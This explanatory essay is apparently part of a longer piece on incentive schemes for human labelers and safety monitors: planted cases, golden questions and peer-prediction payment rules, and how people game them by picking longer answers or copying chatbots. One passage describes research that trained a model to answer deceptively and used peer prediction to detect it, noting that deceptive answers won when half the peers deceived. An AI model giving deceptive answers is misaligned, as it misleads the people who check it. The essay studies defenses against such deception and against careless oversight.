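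The improvement didn't extend to targets that the researchers never planted. When students were looking for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding the O. Eye tracking showed that after seeing many planted examples of one target, people looked first at shapes that resembled it, which may explain the result. People did get somewhat better at finding a target that made up a fifth of the planted cases, so planting a mixture of cases can help with more than one kind of problem.

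Letters on a screen are much simpler than conversations, and the targets in these experiments were far more common than dangerous conversations. If the result also holds for conversations, and a developer plants only questions about nerve agents, its monitors may get better at finding those but still miss fraud or threats of violence. The developer also can't plant examples of dangers nobody has thought of yet.

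Riz à Porta and colleagues found that most of the unrealistic images were among loose items in trays, and they recommend placing more of the fake threats inside bags. They would still keep some in the trays so that screeners have a reason to look there. A developer should likewise hide some planted cases in conversations about recipes or homework, which monitors would otherwise learn to skim.

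## Can paying people by how they match each other replace checking?

Golden questions and planted cases work only if somebody knows the right answer. Without an answer key, a developer can still give two people the same task and pay them based on how their answers compare. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that score a person's report by its statistical relation to other people's reports. If such a rule worked well enough, developers could stop paying experts to check labels.

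### Why plain agreement fails

The simplest rule pays two labelers whenever they choose the same answer, much as the ESP Game gave players points for typing the same word. Suppose two careful labelers each pick the better of two answers 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They will both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they will be paid 82% of the time. If they both always click A without reading, they will be paid every time.

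Paying for plain agreement also discourages honest reports of anything unusual. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers break the rules, and two monitors each judge 90% of answers correctly. When the first monitor sees an apparent violation, the second has only a 36% chance of flagging it too, because most apparent violations are false alarms. A monitor paid for agreeing can therefore expect to earn more by clearing the answer.

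### Paying for a good prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) describes a way to pay monitors that rewards honest reports of unusual cases. The monitor still reports only "violation" or "fine". The system uses this report to predict what the second monitor will say, and pays the first monitor according to how accurate the prediction is.

In the example, the system treats a report of a violation as a prediction that the second monitor has a 36% chance of flagging the answer, and a report of "fine" as a prediction of 10%. It can score either prediction with the (r − x)² penalty described earlier, where x is now 1 if the second monitor flags the answer and 0 otherwise. A monitor who has seen an apparent violation believes that 36% is right, so an honest report gives the lowest expected penalty. If the largest possible penalty is $10, calling the answer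 fine would cost the monitor an average of 64 cents more than reporting the violation.

Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, which means that no monitor can gain by changing their behavior alone. But clearing every case is also an equilibrium, and it leaves the monitors better off. Each loses 11 cents per case when they all do it, compared with $1.13 when they are all honest. To use the system, the developer also has to know beforehand how common violations are and how accurate the monitors are, which the developer may have been hoping to learn from the monitors.

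The method in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) gets this knowledge by asking people for it. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share. If 30% of labelers prefer the shorter of two replies and the average prediction was 20%, choosing the shorter reply scores log(0.3 / 0.2), or 0.41, and choosing the longer one scores log(0.7 / 0.8), or −0.13.

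The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. People who prefer the shorter reply think that preference is more common than others think it is, so they also expect the group to underestimate how common it is. Even someone who expects to be in the minority therefore has a reason to answer honestly.

But labelers have to answer an extra question about every pair, and the mathematical guarantee holds only if a very large number of people judge each one, while developers usually buy a few labels per pair. A later version works with small groups, but it pays the maximum when everyone gives the same answer.

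### Subtracting the agreement anyone could get

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, ask for nothing except the labels. They assume that each person does several similar tasks, and they use the other tasks to estimate how often two people would agree without looking. The rule is

score = agreement on a shared task − expected agreement on different tasks

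The first term is 1 if both people gave the shared task the same label and 0 if they didn't. The second term comes from tasks that only one of the two people labeled. If the first person chose A on a share a of their separate tasks, and the second on a share b of theirs, the term is

a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if each tossed a coin weighted toward their usual answer. In the simplest version, the system picks a different task from each person and subtracts 1 if the two labels match.

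Suppose A is the better answer in half of all pairs, careful labelers are right 90% of the time and quick ones 60%.

| First labeler | Second labeler | Agreement on a shared pair | Agreement on different pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Quick | Careful | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Quick | Quick | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Always chooses A | Careful | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
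| Always chooses A | Always chooses A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Always choosing A now earns nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, if people can't tell the tasks apart beforehand, no equilibrium pays more than the one in which everybody works carefully and reports honestly. If everyone reversed their labels, they would earn the same amount, but it would take the same effort and nobody has a reason to start.

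The rule can be affordable. In the earlier example, a careful comparison takes four extra minutes, worth $2 to the labeler. If the other labelers are careful, taking care raises the average score by 0.24, so the developer has to pay about $8.33 per point to cover that $2. A careful labeler then earns an average of $2.67 per comparison on top of the basic $1. That comes to $267 for 100 comparisons, a little more than the golden-question bonus of $221, and no expert has to write an answer key. However, the developer needs two people to label each pair.

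The reward for care also depends on how careful everyone else is. If the others all rush, a labeler scores 0.08 by being careful and 0.02 by rushing. The difference is worth only 50 cents, so this labeler will rush too. Doubling the value of a point would make care worthwhile once a third of the others are careful. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that even a small share of trusted people, who always do their best, can remove the equilibria in which nobody tries, provided the points are worth enough. In this example, if 5% of the other labelers are trusted and the rest rush, each point has to be worth about $29.

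This payment rule works poorly when one label is rare. Two monitors who are each right 90% of the time earn an average of 0.32 points if half the answers break the rules, but 0.06 if 5% do. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, they earn about 0.001, so the developer would have to make each point worth some 250 times as much to give them the same incentive as in the first case.

### Cheap shared signals

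Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that people who make no effort report something unrelated to what others report on the same task, like a coin toss. This assumption fails when workers base their reports on an answer's length or a chatbot's verdict, because many workers can read either with little effort and so agree without judging quality.

Two labelers who always pick the longer answer agree on every shared pair. If the platform shows the longer answer as A half the time, they also choose the same letter half the time when judging different pairs. Their average score is therefore 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, while honest work scores 0.32. Two labelers who paste the task into the same chatbot also score up to 0.50, or slightly less if it sometimes gives different answers to the same task.

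Always picking the longer answer pays badly if no one else does it. If the longer answer is better 60% of the time, a labeler who always picks it earns 0.08 when paired with careful labelers, but a careful labeler earns the same amount when paired with people who pick by length. Once more than about 36% of the other labelers pick by length, doing the same earns more than reading carefully, even before counting the time it saves.

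A chatbot is a bigger problem if it is as accurate as a careful labeler and its mistakes are unrelated to the labeler's. A labeler who copies it earns 0.32 when paired with a careful person and up to 0.50 when paired with another copier, so copying never pays less than reading. Estimates of chatbot use by online workers range from 1% to 84%, so a developer can't assume that copiers will rarely be paired with each other.

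*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that no payment rule based only on people's reports can fully solve this problem. In its example, students grade one another's essays and can see length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance. Suppose students who judge quality agree exactly as often, and in the same patterns, as students who look only at length. The rule must then pay both groups the same. Looking at length takes no effort, so all the students would be better off doing that.

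The proof shows that every rule that uses no prior knowledge of these patterns fails in some situation, but it doesn't show how often such situations arise.

A developer that knows which shortcut people use can correct for it. For the subtraction, it can choose two different pairs in which the longer answer appears in the same position. People who pick by length will then agree on those pairs too, so their score falls from 0.50 to 0, while careful labelers still score about 0.31.

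The same correction works less well for a chatbot. The developer can choose pairs on which the chatbot prefers the same position, which reduces the score of anyone who copies it to 0. But if the chatbot is right 90% of the time, careful labelers score only about 0.12, because most of the time when they agree with each other, they also agree with the chatbot. The developer also has to know which chatbot labelers are using.

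### Preference comparisons

Preference comparisons don't quite fit Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, because the comparisons aren't interchangeable tasks. If most people prefer reply A to reply B, and B to reply C, most will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this pattern to set pay for comparisons, and each labeler has to judge only one pair.

Suppose a labeler says that reply A is better than reply B. The system finds a second labeler who compared another reply, C, with B, and a third labeler who compared C with A. The first labeler gains a point if the second preferred C to B, gains another if the third preferred A to C, and loses a point for each opposite answer. Someone who really thinks A is better than B should expect C to beat B more often than it beats A.

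The total is 2 points if the three labels rank the replies in the order A, C, B, −2 if they form a cycle (A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A), and 0 otherwise. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that it pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy, except the one in which everyone reverses their answers.

The researchers tested the rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. They picked people of the same sex and similar age and background who had spent more than five minutes on the ranking. More than 75% would have received a positive payment for their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The researchers report that the rule also worked in more mixed groups. The test shows that the rule can recognize real preferences, but nobody was working for the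 payment, so it doesn't show that the rule makes people more careful.

This rule, too, pays labelers more for picking the longer reply than for reading carefully. If they all pick the longer reply, the three labels never go in a circle and the average payment is 0.67 points, compared with 0.43 if they all read carefully and are right 90% of the time. The theory also doesn't cover effort, because Chen, Feng and Yu assume that labelers already know which reply they prefer and only have to decide whether to say so.

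*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) includes both effort and honesty in a model designed for RLHF. One requirement is that a group of labelers who know nothing about the replies can't settle into an equilibrium. The paper proposes a method called Acyclic Peer Agreement but does not yet prove that it meets the requirements.

### Written answers

Language models have made it possible to apply peer prediction to text. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) use a model to estimate how likely one person's review is, given another person's review of the same paper or restaurant. A reviewer earns more if their review makes the other one easier to predict. In the deposit example, a comment that answer B cites an invented law would help the model predict what another careful labeler wrote,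 but a comment that B "could be clearer" would not.

A shallow review can also predict another shallow review, for example when both repeat the paper's abstract. Lu and colleagues therefore tested a second version that rewards a review only for information that isn't in a summary of the paper. They also had a language model rewrite the reviews in a standard style, so that people wouldn't earn money for sounding alike.

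Human reviews from a machine learning conference scored higher on average than GPT-4's reviews, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's. Subtracting the summary increased the penalty for machine-written reviews. But the researchers replaced only one person's review at a time, so they didn't test what happens when two people use the same chatbot. Those models are also old, and a current one may write reviews that predict a human expert's opinion much better.

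### Scoring models instead of people

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to judge AI models. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one answer is before and after reading another. An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict the others.

The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Peer prediction worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

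In other tests, the method became better at detecting deception as the size gap between the expert and the other models grew. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one misleads it more. This could help developers whose models can answer questions that the people or software checking them can't.

The method still depends on the peers. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half of the models were deceptive. The method resisted deception better with a much smaller expert. Scores also tracked accuracy closely in mathematics but hardly at all in the humanities. Developers can stop models from communicating during a test more easily than they can stop people working at home, but models trained on similar text may still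 make the same mistakes.

### What people do when they can coordinate

A developer would want to know how people respond to these rules before using them to pay labelers. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran what they describe as the first controlled online experiment to test this. They recruited 1,988 people on Mechanical Turk to play 861 games about Halloween.

In each round, the players visited a house chosen at random from two types. One type gave out M&M's 20% of the time and the other did so 70% of the time. Both gave out gummy bears otherwise. Each player secretly received one candy and told a clown which kind it was. The clown couldn't check, so he paid players according to how their claims compared with each other's. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds together and saw a summary of the others' claims after each round.

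The payment rules came from a later version of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's method, so honesty was always an equilibrium.

| Payment for everyone making the same claim | Games that settled on fixed claims, whatever the candy | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% on M&M's alone | 5% |
| $1.50 for either | 36% on gummy bears alone | Under 4% |
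| 80 cents, but one player could get 90 cents by differing | Under 5% | None |
| 15 cents, well below the average for honesty | Under 2% | None |

The last two versions discouraged players from all making the same claim, but the players didn't become honest as a group. Other people played alone for a flat 90 cents per round, and two thirds of them told the truth throughout.

These results are a serious warning, but the game differed from labeling in ways that made honesty less likely under peer prediction and more likely under flat pay. Players learned which candy they had without any effort, so telling the truth was easiest when their pay didn't depend on what they reported. A labeler on flat pay, however, can save time by not reading. The players also met the same partners many times and saw what they claimed, while a platform can pair labelers at random and hide their answers from each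 other. The researchers didn't test Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, under which always claiming M&M's would have earned nothing.

Other experiments have been more encouraging. Workers in Shaw, Horton and Chen's experiment became more accurate when they could lose money for disagreeing with others. Gao, Mao and colleagues describe a survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the survey used Prelec's truth serum. But the psychologists only had to be honest about what they already knew, not make an effort to find something out.

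Explaining the rules takes work too. The Halloween players read an eleven-page tutorial, mostly pictures, and 79% of those who attempted the quiz eventually passed. A labeler who doesn't understand the formula may decide it is safest to guess what everyone else will say.

### A few checks or many peers

Developers could combine peer prediction with audits by comparing some labels with an expert's and scoring the rest against other labelers'. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compared this with a simpler scheme that pays labelers for agreeing with the expert on the checked labels and a flat amount for the others. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the simpler scheme needs no more expert checks than the combined one, and often fewer.

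Suppose every labeler picks the longer answer, each point is worth $20, and careful reading costs the labeler $2 in time. Suppose also that the expert is always right and that the developer scores checked labels with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, using the expert as the second labeler. On a checked label, a labeler who reads carefully then earns an average of $6 more than one who picks by length.

If unchecked labels earn flat pay, one labeler gains by starting to read when the developer checks at least a third of all labels. With peer prediction, the same labeler would lose $8.40 on each unchecked label by no longer matching the others, so the developer would have to check 72% of labels. If the developer instead aimed to make the group better off when everyone reads than when everyone picks by length, it would still have to check 58%.

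The simpler scheme also gives each labeler the same reason to be careful whatever the others do. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown had already used it for peer grading in a large university class and report that it worked well over three years.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) view peer prediction more favorably in *Spot Check Equivalence*. They rate a payment rule by the share of tasks a developer would have to check against the right answers to motivate people equally well. This share, the rule's spot check equivalence, is 1 if the rule works as well as checking every task and 0 if it works no better than paying at random.

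In one simulation, 50 workers labeled 500 tasks, with five workers on each task and higher pay for those who ranked higher. The workers' accuracy followed patterns from a real Mechanical Turk project. At a moderate level of effort, several rules, including a descendant of Dasgupta and Ghosh's, did almost as well as checking half of the tasks. Paying for plain agreement did better than checking 60% of them, which would save the developer 300 expert answers.

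Plain agreement did so well partly because the simulated workers always reported what they saw. They couldn't collude to click A every time, and when they put in less effort, their answers became more random instead of following a shared shortcut. Xu and colleagues say their results refute, or at least qualify, the claim in the other paper's subtitle that "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse".

The two papers are compatible because Xu and colleagues ask how cheaply a rule can keep people working when their reports are honest, while Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown ask how many checks a developer needs in case everyone takes the same shortcut. A developer buying preference comparisons should worry more about the second question, because labelers can see the length of every answer and many have access to the same chatbots.

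### Where peer scores can help an audit

Peer prediction is most promising for tasks where careful people usually agree, every label is fairly common, and answer keys are expensive. An example is judging whether a reply answers the user's question. The developer also needs a large group of labelers who don't know their partners, and some evidence that the labelers aren't using the same shortcut. If the developer can afford to check only 5% of the labels, peer scores could then add a useful incentive on the other 95%.

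Paying people by how they match each other works poorly for judgments of taste. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a labeler who reads every pair carefully but shares other people's preferences only half the time earns an average of 0, the same as someone who tosses a coin. Chen, Feng and Yu also warn that their rule may fail when people are sharply divided. Labelers with unusual views would have a reason to hide them or leave, although a developer that serves many kinds of users needs to hear from them.

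The developer can avoid most of these problems by basing pay on audits and using peer scores to decide whose work to audit more closely. Over 100 shared pairs, a careful labeler with careful partners should total about 32 points, usually between 20 and 45. A quick labeler with the same partners should total about 8. A low total could mean carelessness or unusual taste, and an expert can find out which by reading some of the labels and asking the labeler for reasons.

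The developer should also check very high totals. Two labelers who score 49 out of 50 agree more often than careful people normally would on pairs like these. The developer can test them with the pairs described earlier, in which the shorter answer is clearly better, and then with pairs that popular chatbots get wrong.
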